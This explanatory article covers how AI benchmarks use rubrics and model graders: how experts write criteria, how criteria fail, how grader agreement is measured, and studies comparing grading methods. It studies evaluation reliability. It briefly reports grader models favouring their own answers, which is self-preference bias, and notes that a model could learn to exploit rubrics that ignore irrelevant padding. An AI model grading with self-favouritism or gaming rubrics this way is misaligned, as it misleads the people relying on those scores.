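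OpenAI's mental-health simulations are adversarial, so excessive politeness may be less of a problem there. But a simulated user who keeps pushing for a bad reply can still be unlike a person in distress. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests in this field rely mainly on small simulated sets whose relation to real use is unknown. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly below its predecessor in all three of OpenAI's simulations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and it planned to investigate the difference.

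### When conversations diverge

With a fixed history, every model answers the same text, but with a simulated user, two models soon end up in different conversations. For example, one model might ask early on whether the father takes any medicines, prompting the simulated user to mention warfarin, while the other doesn't ask and the subject never comes up. A criterion about warning of bleeding then applies only to the first conversation, so a test that drops criteria when they don't apply would reward the model that failed to ask.

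Differences in difficulty can also build up. If a poor second reply upsets the simulated user, the model has to deal with an angrier person for the rest of the conversation, and that one mistake lowers its share of compliant messages. This may fairly reflect real conversations, but it makes the per-message score a poor measure of how well two models handle the same situation.

Designers can limit the problem by starting every model from the same scenarios, running each scenario several times and writing criteria that apply whatever path the conversation takes. They can check the results with a fixed-history test of the same skill, which removes the differences in path. For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

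## Who writes the criteria, and what makes them good?

A rubric score measures only how fully an answer or a conversation meets the criteria the rubric's writer chose. If the writer forgot something important or included something pointless, careful grading can't fix the result.

### How experts wrote the LifeSciBench rubrics

A group of 173 scientists wrote LifeSciBench's tasks and its 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each scientist had a relevant PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds of expert review, with no limit on revisions.

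Reviewers checked that the rubric required only what the question asked for, that the task needed scientific judgment as well as recall, that the facts were right, and that spelling and formatting caused no confusion. Each task also needed either a verifiable answer or a strong consensus, defined as agreement among at least 90% of the experts, which means all of them when there are fewer than ten.

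Liu and colleagues list six principles for a criterion:

- Specific: it describes a concrete property of the answer.
- Atomic: it covers a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint.
- Checkable: a grader can say yes or no from the answer alone.
- Grounded: the task, its files, accepted facts or expert consensus support it.
- Non-redundant: it doesn't score the same requirement a second time.
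- Useful: it rewards what helps with the scientific decision, beyond being correct.

The cervical cancer task described earlier shows how hard these rules are to follow. Its criterion on enfortumab vedotin isn't atomic, because it asks for both the drug and a caveat about its status. The prompt asks for one or two therapies, with figures for those targets only, but 15 of the 76 published points go to three targets for which the rubric rewards no treatment. An answer that covered only the other two targets, NECTIN4 and HER3, would lose those 15 points for following the instructions, though it could still pass with 61 points, or 80%.

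A separate group of 453 reviewers later rated the finished tasks, and between 96.5% and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic, well grounded, suited to the skills in question and useful. That is good evidence about the tasks, but a reviewer could agree with all of it and still overlook a bad criterion among 25. For PRBench, an independent expert checked the criteria more directly, marking each one "agree" or "disagree". Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9% agreement, so another expert would dispute, on average, one or two criteria in a rubric of 25.

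### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose a doctor adds this criterion to the warfarin rubric: "The answer deals responsibly with the danger of bleeding." Two graders could understand "responsibly" differently, and a "no" wouldn't show what the answer had left out. The doctor could write these criteria instead:

1. The answer says that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin needs emergency care.
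2. The answer says that a headache after a fall or a blow to the head needs emergency care.
3. The answer names at least one other sign of serious bleeding (for example, black stools or blood in the urine).

A grader needs little medical knowledge to check these, and the first two help the user choose between a pharmacy and a hospital. But the list leaves out other things a responsible answer might do, such as asking whether the father has fallen. The doctor has to add them or accept that answers get no credit for them.

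Short examples like those in the third criterion seem to help. When Sharma and colleagues added them to yes-or-no criteria, agreement between model graders and humans rose by about one to three points on a 100-point scale. But when a language model expanded and reworded the criteria, agreement fell from 72–76 to 51–56, probably because the new wording changed the meaning or emphasis.

Detailed criteria matter less when a question has an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models graded the same answers with the full rubric and with only its official answer. Removing the criteria and scoring levels made no measurable difference.

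None of the doctor's three criteria addresses the user's question of whether ibuprofen is safe, so a strict reviewer at LifeSciBench might remove them as unrequested. ResearchRubrics deliberately includes many such requirements. The LifeSciBench rule protects models from arbitrary demands, but it is too strict for advice to lay people, who often don't know what to ask. A more sensible rule would be to keep an unrequested point if leaving it out could harm users or change their decision.

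### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* sorts bad rubrics into nine types, which it calls the Rubric Failure Taxonomy, or RIFT. The examples in this table are invented for the warfarin question:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the risk well" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol", with no dose for the grader to check against |
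| Non-atomic criterion | "Advises against ibuprofen, gives the reason and names an alternative", as one all-or-nothing item |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the bleeding risk |
| Misalignment | "Describes how warfarin was discovered" |
| Rigidity | "Recommends paracetamol by a particular brand name" |
| Redundancy | "Advises against ibuprofen" and "Tells the user not to buy ibuprofen" |
| Hackability | "Lists at least five warnings", whatever they are |
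| Miscalibrated weights | 5 points for a polite tone, 1 for advising against ibuprofen |

The first three make graders disagree. The others can produce consistent scores that measure the wrong thing, so high agreement between graders doesn't rule them out.

To test whether software can detect these faults, the researchers took 60 rubrics that experts had written for AI agents' tasks and had a model damage them in known ways. They then calculated 17 measures for each version, such as the number of criteria and the amount of overlap. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the right fault out of eight in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it was wrong, it mostly confused similar faults, such as misalignment and rigidity. The eight faults exclude miscalibrated weights, which the researchers tested separately.

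Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and the rubric, was right in 56.7% of cases. It found none of the 60 ungrounded rubrics and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. But the comparison favors the classifier, which could compare each damaged rubric with its original, while someone with a new rubric has no clean version to use. Some of the "undamaged" rubrics may also have had real faults, in which case the model was right not to classify them as sound.

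The same caution applies to the earlier finding that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more points to less necessary criteria. GPT-5.5 judged necessity by playing all five members of an expert panel. The finding therefore shows that the model and the experts who wrote the rubrics disagreed about what mattered, but not who was right.

Human-written rubrics have faults, though. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) left the chemistry section of a professional benchmark out of its experiments because the expert criteria were sometimes vague or hedged and made inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

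### Can a model write the rubric instead?

The main reason to let a model write the criteria is to save human time. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, about 28 hours per prompt or a little over an hour per criterion. At the same pace, a benchmark the size of LifeSciBench would take more than 20,000 hours.

The hours covered the work of three people per prompt. One wrote the prompt and the criteria, another gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third independently did the final review. Sharma and colleagues didn't have models suggest criteria because they worried that people who only check a model's draft stay too close to it. They used "expert" more loosely than LifeSciBench did, to mean someone with a strong background in science or technology and skill in designing tasks. These experts chose familiar subjects but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

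*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse model-written rubrics are. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had chosen the better answer. It includes only difficult pairs, where the instruction was complex, the worse answer looked better because it was longer or more polished, or a plausible conclusion hid bad reasoning.

For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer combined the two lists, keeping only what both supported and removing anything vague or inessential. Most of the final rubrics had four to six criteria. Models then picked the better answer in each pair, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They did this with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

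| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The human rubric added 22 to 28 percentage points for all seven models in this comparison. Having the models write more rubrics or revise them repeatedly barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per question, but only about 57% with as many as 32 rubrics of its own.

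The models' rubrics often missed what the question depended on. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models reproduced 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched no human criterion.

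Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That is too harsh, since a criterion can be valid even if two annotators didn't think of it. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected pairs that mislead a superficial judge. But it is too large to dismiss, and the annotators never saw the answers, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the preferred answers.

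Newer methods give the model more help writing rubrics. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a model that was shown rubrics for similar questions wrote more complete but also more repetitive rubrics, which still fell short of human-written ones. Rubricon has a model write five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria to fill gaps and removes misleading ones.

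With GPT-5.1 as the writer, Rubricon chose the better answer in 59.8% of RubricBench pairs. This counts only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100, so it isn't comparable with the table. Its rankings of eight models' answers had an average correlation with rankings from the expert rubrics of .516 on finance and law questions from PRBench and .385 on everyday consumer questions. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics Rubricon produces, and expect this to take much less time than writing them from scratch.

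These experiments used models that are no longer the best available, and stronger ones may write better criteria. For now, a model's draft is useful for suggestions, preferably after an expert has written a first list, so that the draft doesn't determine what the expert looks for.

### Selecting criteria statistically

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, start from a large pool of candidate criteria and use statistics to decide which ones to keep. Their method first removes criteria that model judges can't apply consistently. Several judges check the same criterion on many answers, and the method calculates:

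consistency = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + answers judged)

If three judges agree on 13 of 15 answers, the result is 14 ÷ 17, or 0.82, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold tested, 0.80. If they agree on only 12, the result is 0.76 and the criterion is dropped. An older method required the judges to agree on every answer. If each judge made independent errors 5% of the time, a good criterion would pass that test on 15 answers only about 10% of the time.

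The method then uses item response theory, a set of statistical tools from educational testing, to estimate how well each remaining criterion separates the models. A criterion's information at a given ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that a model of that ability meets the criterion and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. When a is equal, a criterion that a model has a 50% chance of meeting gives about five times as much information as one it has a 95% chance of meeting. The method adds criteria one by one, favoring those that separate models at ability levels the list doesn't yet cover well.

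On financial tasks that ask for a decision, 49 criteria chosen this way were enough to reach a correlation of .95 with a ranking based on a separate half of the pool, compared with 131 criteria chosen at random. On financial tasks about weighing evidence, the numbers were 28 and 51. This reduces the work of grading many models, though random selection is a weak baseline.

The evidence that the method makes verdicts more accurate is weaker. On the legal answers from JudgmentBench, the consistency filter raised agreement between model judges and humans from .604 to .743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the higher figure covers only the criteria the filter kept, and discarding hard-to-judge criteria would likely raise agreement anyway. A criterion's consistency score also correlated only weakly (.127) with agreement between model judges and humans on that criterion.

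Model judges can agree because they make the same mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model clarified the parts of a rubric where a panel of model judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with humans. Anyone who uses agreement between models to select or rewrite criteria therefore needs to check the results against some human verdicts.

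Selecting for information also drops any criterion that every current model meets, such as advising against ibuprofen. That makes sense for ranking today's models, but the test would then miss a later model that recommends the drug. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety requirements that every attempt meets, and argues that someone should compare such a criterion with the task before deleting it. Statistical selection also can't add a criterion that nobody put in the pool.

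### What a rubric cannot foresee

Some gaps in a rubric become visible only when its writer sees real attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. The rubric checks the column's label, the sums and whether the other sheets are unchanged. An attempt that uses formulas and one that pastes in the numbers both get full marks, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data.

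Their system, RubricCraft, compares several attempts at a task, looks for differences that no criterion covers and for criteria that good attempts fail, and then revises the rubric. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, 29.5% of wrong outputs passed its rubrics, compared with 42.6% for rubrics the same model wrote from the task and the starting spreadsheet. Some of that advantage may come from RubricCraft also having information about how the correct spreadsheet differed from the starting one. RubricCraft used an average of 575,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to build the rubric for each task.

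RubricCraft accepted 20 rubrics after seeing a single attempt, then revised them after seeing attempts from three families of models. Model reviewers audited 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. In 11 of the 19 tasks, the supposedly correct spreadsheet was wrong. But one kind of harmful revision made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement among models doesn't prove that the rubric is at fault.

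A rubric can also reject a correct answer because it uses reasoning the rubric doesn't list. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the simple example of a multiple-choice question about which number is prime. One proposed criterion requires two separate steps of reasoning, but a good answer can justify the choice of 29 in one. The paper's test is to take a good answer that fails the criterion and edit it until it passes. If the edited answer is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. A human reviewer can run this test on a few criteria at a time.

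When a writer can't list every valid route, the grading instructions have to allow for routes the rubric leaves out. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to prove theorems, tells the grader to match the steps of a different valid proof to the rubric items that play the same logical role. Nagl recommends scoring alternative legal solutions on separate paths and judging later steps in light of the candidate's own earlier decision. In *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, when an answer disagrees with the reference solution, both are checked against the question. One question allowed two readings of "logarithmic derivatives", and the graders accepted both.

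Facts can change after experts write the criteria. In the cervical cancer task, the required caveat about enfortumab vedotin will be out of date if the drug becomes an established treatment. An up-to-date answer would then lose the six points that an outdated one would earn. LifeSciBench lets models search the internet, so a model could find the new information and lose points for reporting it. Nagl recommends keeping numbered versions of a rubric, which at least shows which standard was used for each score. For medical and legal tests, each criterion that depends on current practice should also have a review date.

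Expert disagreement is harder to deal with, because it may be that neither side is wrong. LifeSciBench's 90% rule and RubricBench's merged lists remove contested points, which makes grading fairer but also removes some of the questions on which professionals most need judgment. LifeSciBench is meant to test ambiguous work with several judgment calls, but its rule probably favors cases where experts make the same call.

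*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of patients' need for care, keeps ambiguous cases and scores them separately from those on which physicians agree. Where physicians agree, it checks whether the model chose the right level of urgency. For ambiguous cases, it checks whether the model's judgments reflect the uncertainty among physicians. A rubric for open-ended answers could similarly give points for either defensible view if the answer supports it, and for saying that experts disagree.

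## How far can an automatic grader be trusted?

Even a good rubric needs a grader that applies it correctly, and in most of the tests described so far the grader is a language model. Researchers check its accuracy by having experts grade a sample of the same answers with the same rubric, without seeing the model's verdicts. They often report the percentage of verdicts that match, which can make a poor grader look good.

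### Agreement and chance

Suppose an expert and a model grader each check the same 100 criteria:

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Grader: not met | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 90 criteria. But a grader that marked everything as met, without reading a word, would agree with the expert on 80. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

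kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each marked 80% of the criteria as met at random, they would both say "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that marks everything as met would get 0.

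*BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological image analysis, reports results much like this example. Its grader passed 27% of the items that an expert had failed and failed 7% of those the expert had passed, for 87% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.67. These agreement figures exclude items that either the grader or the expert declined to judge. The grader declined to judge 20% of items, most of which the expert could decide, so the figures probably overstate how well it agrees with the expert.

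On the items that BIABench classes as critical, the grader agreed with the expert 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert failed 8 of these 221 items, and the grader caught four of them. A grader that passed every item would have agreed 96% of the time, so the high agreement is almost no evidence that this grader can spot a critical fault.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of criteria that the answers meet. Suppose the grader in the table keeps the same error rates, wrongly passing 25% of unmet criteria and wrongly failing about 6% of met ones, but is used on a test where answers meet 95% of the criteria. Raw agreement rises to 93%, while kappa falls to 0.48. Validation studies should publish the two error rates, which are more informative than either raw agreement or kappa.

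An automatic grader's average score can match an expert's even when the two disagree on individual answers. In the table, the five wrong passes and five wrong failures cancel out, so both averages are 80%. For *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of decisions about laboratory work, two experts rescored the answers to about a fifth of the questions. In all five categories, the automatic average was within 1.4 percentage points of the experts' average. This is good support for comparing averages, but it gives little assurance that any single answer was graded correctly.

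The experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a grader can match them and how much a very high score can mean. The two LabOPBench experts had a kappa of 0.75. On different material, *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which trains models with rubrics, found a kappa of 0.76 between experts and the openly available model Qwen3-32B over 940 criteria. Larger graders did little better. Many studies can't compare grader-expert agreement with agreement between experts because they have only one expert. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how models clarify problems in computational science, checked its grader against a single annotator on 80 cases and warns that the result does not estimate agreement between experts.

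The rubric also affects how much graders agree. In a small pilot for *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about cell biology, agreement between annotators on identical inputs, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.767 with a rubric designed for research proposals and 0.466 with a checklist designed for critiques. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

Automatic graders do best on narrow requirements. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which has AI agents work on open research problems, compared automatic verdicts with expert reviews of the resulting papers. The verdicts and reviews agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the direction a scientist had set. Agreement was 80% on major weaknesses that the experts raised and 69% on scientific quality and impact. The rubrics didn't cover 11% of the experts' points about quality and impact. One expert complained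 that a paper didn't tell a story, which is hard to turn into a criterion.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

A test designer who finds too many errors can change the grader's instructions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of doing this:

- Single rubric: one request contains the experts' rubric and the answer, and the grader returns a score.
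- List of items: the grader checks each item on the experts' list in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model turns a descriptive rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program adjusts their weights.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- Prompt optimization: software called DSPy repeatedly changes the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

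They tried these methods on four benchmarks with expert scores: school students' essays (PERSUADE), replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), long answers about biology (BioTAQ), and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier (TwistDNA). The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each.

The measure was normalized mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale. An error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 6 is 0.3 points. This table averages the published errors over the five models:

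| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | not tested | not tested |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. Its errors for individual models ranged from 0.038 (GPT-4.1 on TwistDNA) to 0.263 (Claude 3.5 Haiku on BioTAQ). Prompt optimization probably did badly because it adapted the instructions to artificial examples that differed from the real answers. On TwistDNA, it produced the same error, 0.188, with four of the five models, which suggests that those models gave nearly every record the same score.

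RAND's headline finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This reduction shows the benefit of a better model, because the weaker graders used for comparison also used the single rubric. Those graders were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus, an older specialized model, on HarmBench. The evidence that the single rubric is the better method is in the table.

Dev and colleagues also had people without expert training grade some of the material. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on BioTAQ, though the BioTAQ difference could be due to chance. With only three people in each group, this is weak evidence about accuracy. The model was clearly cheaper, by a factor of more than a thousand according to the researchers' estimate.

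### Does this conflict with checking one criterion at a time?

The RAND result is mostly compatible with the earlier finding that graders do better with a separate request for each criterion. Criteria decomposition, the method that did poorly, changes what the grader checks as well as the number of requests. On PERSUADE and HarmBench, it replaced the scale that the experts had used with criteria written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and its weights came from 85 artificial examples. The criteria are probably the problem, as with the model-written rubrics in the previous section.

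The list-of-items method is the right comparison because it keeps the experts' criteria. On BioTAQ, where each answer has between 1 and 22 items to check, this method lowered the error for the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, from 0.263 to 0.155. The error rose slightly for the two larger models, from 0.120 to 0.144 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.131 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

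On TwistDNA, the single rubric did better with all five models. TwistDNA's scale measures how far an agent got with one job, so the steps probably depend on each other. A grader that looks at one step in isolation may therefore misjudge it, which isn't a problem with a list of separate facts about warfarin.

GPT-4o's results are harder to explain, because it did slightly better with everything in one request in the RAND study but much worse in the earlier study of instruction lists. RAND compared total scores, in which wrong verdicts can cancel out, while the other study compared rankings of answers. The tasks and instructions also differed.

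RAND recommends the single rubric by default, and the list of items for small models or long lists once someone has checked it against the single rubric. That advice makes a test like LifeSciBench, with 25 criteria per task, a good candidate for separate checks, and Liu and colleagues do have their grader evaluate each criterion independently. The RAND study is less informative about today's graders because it included no reasoning models, and its BioTAQ answers all came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a current model's.

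### What happens when someone damages the answers

A grader can also be tested without new expert verdicts. *RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, took answers that a grader had already scored and deliberately made them worse by reversing the meaning of some sentences, deleting others at random, or adding irrelevant text. It measured how the score changed as the damage increased, using HealthBench and WildBench, a test built from general questions.

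Reversing statements lowered scores sharply. As the share of reversed sentences grew, the score fell with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be changed before the score fell by a quarter. The published summaries don't include a result for deletion. In principle, deleting a sentence should lower the score only if that sentence was needed to meet a criterion.

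*RubricRobustness* describes the weak response to filler as a blind spot in the graders, but the rubrics may be more at fault. If someone added four paragraphs about gardening to the warfarin reply, the reply would still advise against ibuprofen and explain why, so a careful doctor using the same rubric would have to award the same points. Unless a criterion covers relevance or length, the score can't reflect the padding, and a model can learn to exploit this.

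A weak grader can fail to change its verdict even when the answer or the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model write two answers for each of about 500 HealthBench criteria, one intended to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected pair of opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of cases. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the answer pairs may have been faulty because the model that wrote them was small, although the researchers inspected them by hand.

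Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. It did better than chance, which they take as a sign that the wording influences the grader. The classifier alone doesn't show this. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. The reversal experiments are better evidence that wording matters. The researchers also write that the problem isn't a limitation of the model's capacity, but they tested only one small grader from 2024, so their results can't show that.

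A grader's verdicts should not change when an answer is altered in ways that don't affect its correctness. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers and found that paraphrasing made little difference, while typing errors and filler words lowered the grader's accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it the most, but some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to fail those answers. Changes to the rubric can also affect grading. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the order of the criteria and reworded them without changing their meaning. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable under a method that first converts the rubric into a fixed specification and later adjusts the distribution of scores.

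### A different grader, a different result

Replacing the grader can change a test's conclusions. In the Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch graded reports from three research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria. They used two graders, and the table also includes the scores that the benchmark's creators had obtained with an older one:

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Gemini 3 Flash as grader | Claude Sonnet 3.5 as grader (original) |
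|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

OpenAI's system scored 15 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader than with Sonnet 4.5, a difference about twice the largest gap between first and second place in any column. OpenAI was narrowly ahead in the original scores, but Gemini ranked first with both newer graders, though its lead was statistically significant only with Sonnet 4.5. A ranking should therefore use scores from a single grader, and old answers should be regraded when the grader changes.

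The two newer graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis and on 14–15% of criteria requiring lists or detail. *Into the Unknown* also reports lower agreement on less specific judgments.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested their software on chemistry exams, where teaching assistants had checked students' answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of the human verdicts, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. With the examples, it newly agreed with the teaching assistants on 54 verdicts and newly disagreed on 32. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task, reached 86.8%. If the questions stay the same and many graded answers are available, a specialized grader may be the better choice.

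In a third experiment, language models graded 100 chatbot conversations generated with known faults, using six criteria, most with several levels. Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%, no better than chance. Gemini was usually within one level of the right answer, but it recognized only 14% of the replies that were too long. The reference labels came from a model, so these numbers measure accuracy less directly than a comparison with experts' labels would.

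Common remedies made much less difference than the choice of model. Giving examples and shuffling the order of the options helped GPT-5.4 nano by a few points, hardly affected Gemini and slightly hurt Llama. Each set-up ran only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Grading the same answer twice

A grader can also be inconsistent. Rao and Callison-Burch cite two 2025 studies that found large unexplained variation in models' judgments, including different verdicts from the same model on the same material. Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduces the variation, but many reasoning models don't offer the setting. Dev and colleagues ran each method only once because they had set the temperature to zero.

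Random grading errors affect a test's average less than the score for a single answer. Suppose a grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, independently and on equally weighted criteria. The score for one task with 25 criteria would typically vary by about 6 percentage points from run to run, enough to move many answers across a 70% pass mark. The average over all 19,020 criteria in LifeSciBench would vary by only about 0.2 points.

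Repeated grading with a majority vote also reduces random errors. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong, a vote of three would be wrong less than 3% of the time. In the chatbot experiment, however, using three or five votes raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's. Most of these graders' errors were probably consistent, so repetition can't correct them, and a stable score can still be inaccurate.

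### Graders that favor their own answers

A consistent error is especially damaging if it helps some models more than others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer questions and grade one another. For each grader, they calculated how often it marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the grader is more lenient with its own answers, after allowing for its general leniency.

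The first experiments used tests whose answers software can verify, so differences of opinion couldn't explain the result. On a test of following instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, most graders favored themselves, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20.

GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, so that ratio is based on rare mistakes. Strong models' errors may also be harder to detect, which would inflate it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. The fourth had no cases from GPT-5, so it has no ratio.

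HealthBench has no certain ground truth, so the majority verdict of five models from different families served as the reference. Relative to how it treated models in general, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the largest bias, at nearly 11 points. The Llama models did not clearly favor themselves, and GPT-5 slightly underrated the related model gpt-oss-120b. Self-preference was stronger for negative criteria and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for criteria about following instructions.

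A grader's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because that family's answers may simply be good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) handles this by comparing how different graders ranked the same medical answers. On average, graders ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. Each family's average included the grader's own answer, so the result doesn't separate family preference from self-preference. Seven of the eight graders still favored their own answers without a rubric, so the rubric's wording didn't cause the bias.

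The cause of self-preference is still unclear. Graders might prefer text that resembles what they would have written. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is designed to test this for model families. No model grades its own answers, and the study records the probability each grader assigns to the wording. In Pombal and colleagues' study, self-preference was linked more to answer length and a grader's ability to recognize its own answers than to how predictable the text was.

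Rubrics reduce self-preference, which was much stronger when graders chose the better of two answers. But grading one criterion at a time, which often improves accuracy, produced slightly more self-preference than grading all the criteria together. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Such a panel needs strong members. Pombal and colleagues found that thequality of the members mattered more than their diversity. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot experiment, a panel of three model families scored 57.1%, below the 60.4% for Gemini alone, because one member was guessing. A single strong grader from a company with no model in the test is a simpler option, if one exists.

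### The missing figures for LifeSciBench

OpenAI made LifeSciBench and three of the five models in the benchmark's first comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this interest but don't say which model did the grading. They do describe a suitable check, in which independent experts scored a sample of responses with the same rubrics and the researchers compared those scores with the automatic grades, especially on tasks with many files or exact outputs.

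The preprint says it reports the correlation between the scores, average error, agreement on passes and failures, and patterns of disagreement. Neither the main text nor the appendices on disclosures, task categories and rubric writing give any of these results. The high ratings from the 453 reviewers can't replace them, because the reviewers assessed the tasks, not the grader.

The omission matters when results are close. GPT-5.5 averaged 51.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.5%. If an OpenAI model did the grading and favored GPT-5.5 even a quarter as much as GPT-5 favored itself on HealthBench, Gemini would actually be ahead. GPT-Rosalind scored 57.6%, so this kind of bias probably couldn't explain its whole lead over Gemini, but it could explain much of it. OpenAI could largely settle the question by naming the grader and publishing its error rates for each company's models.

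## Can a model score higher without answering better?

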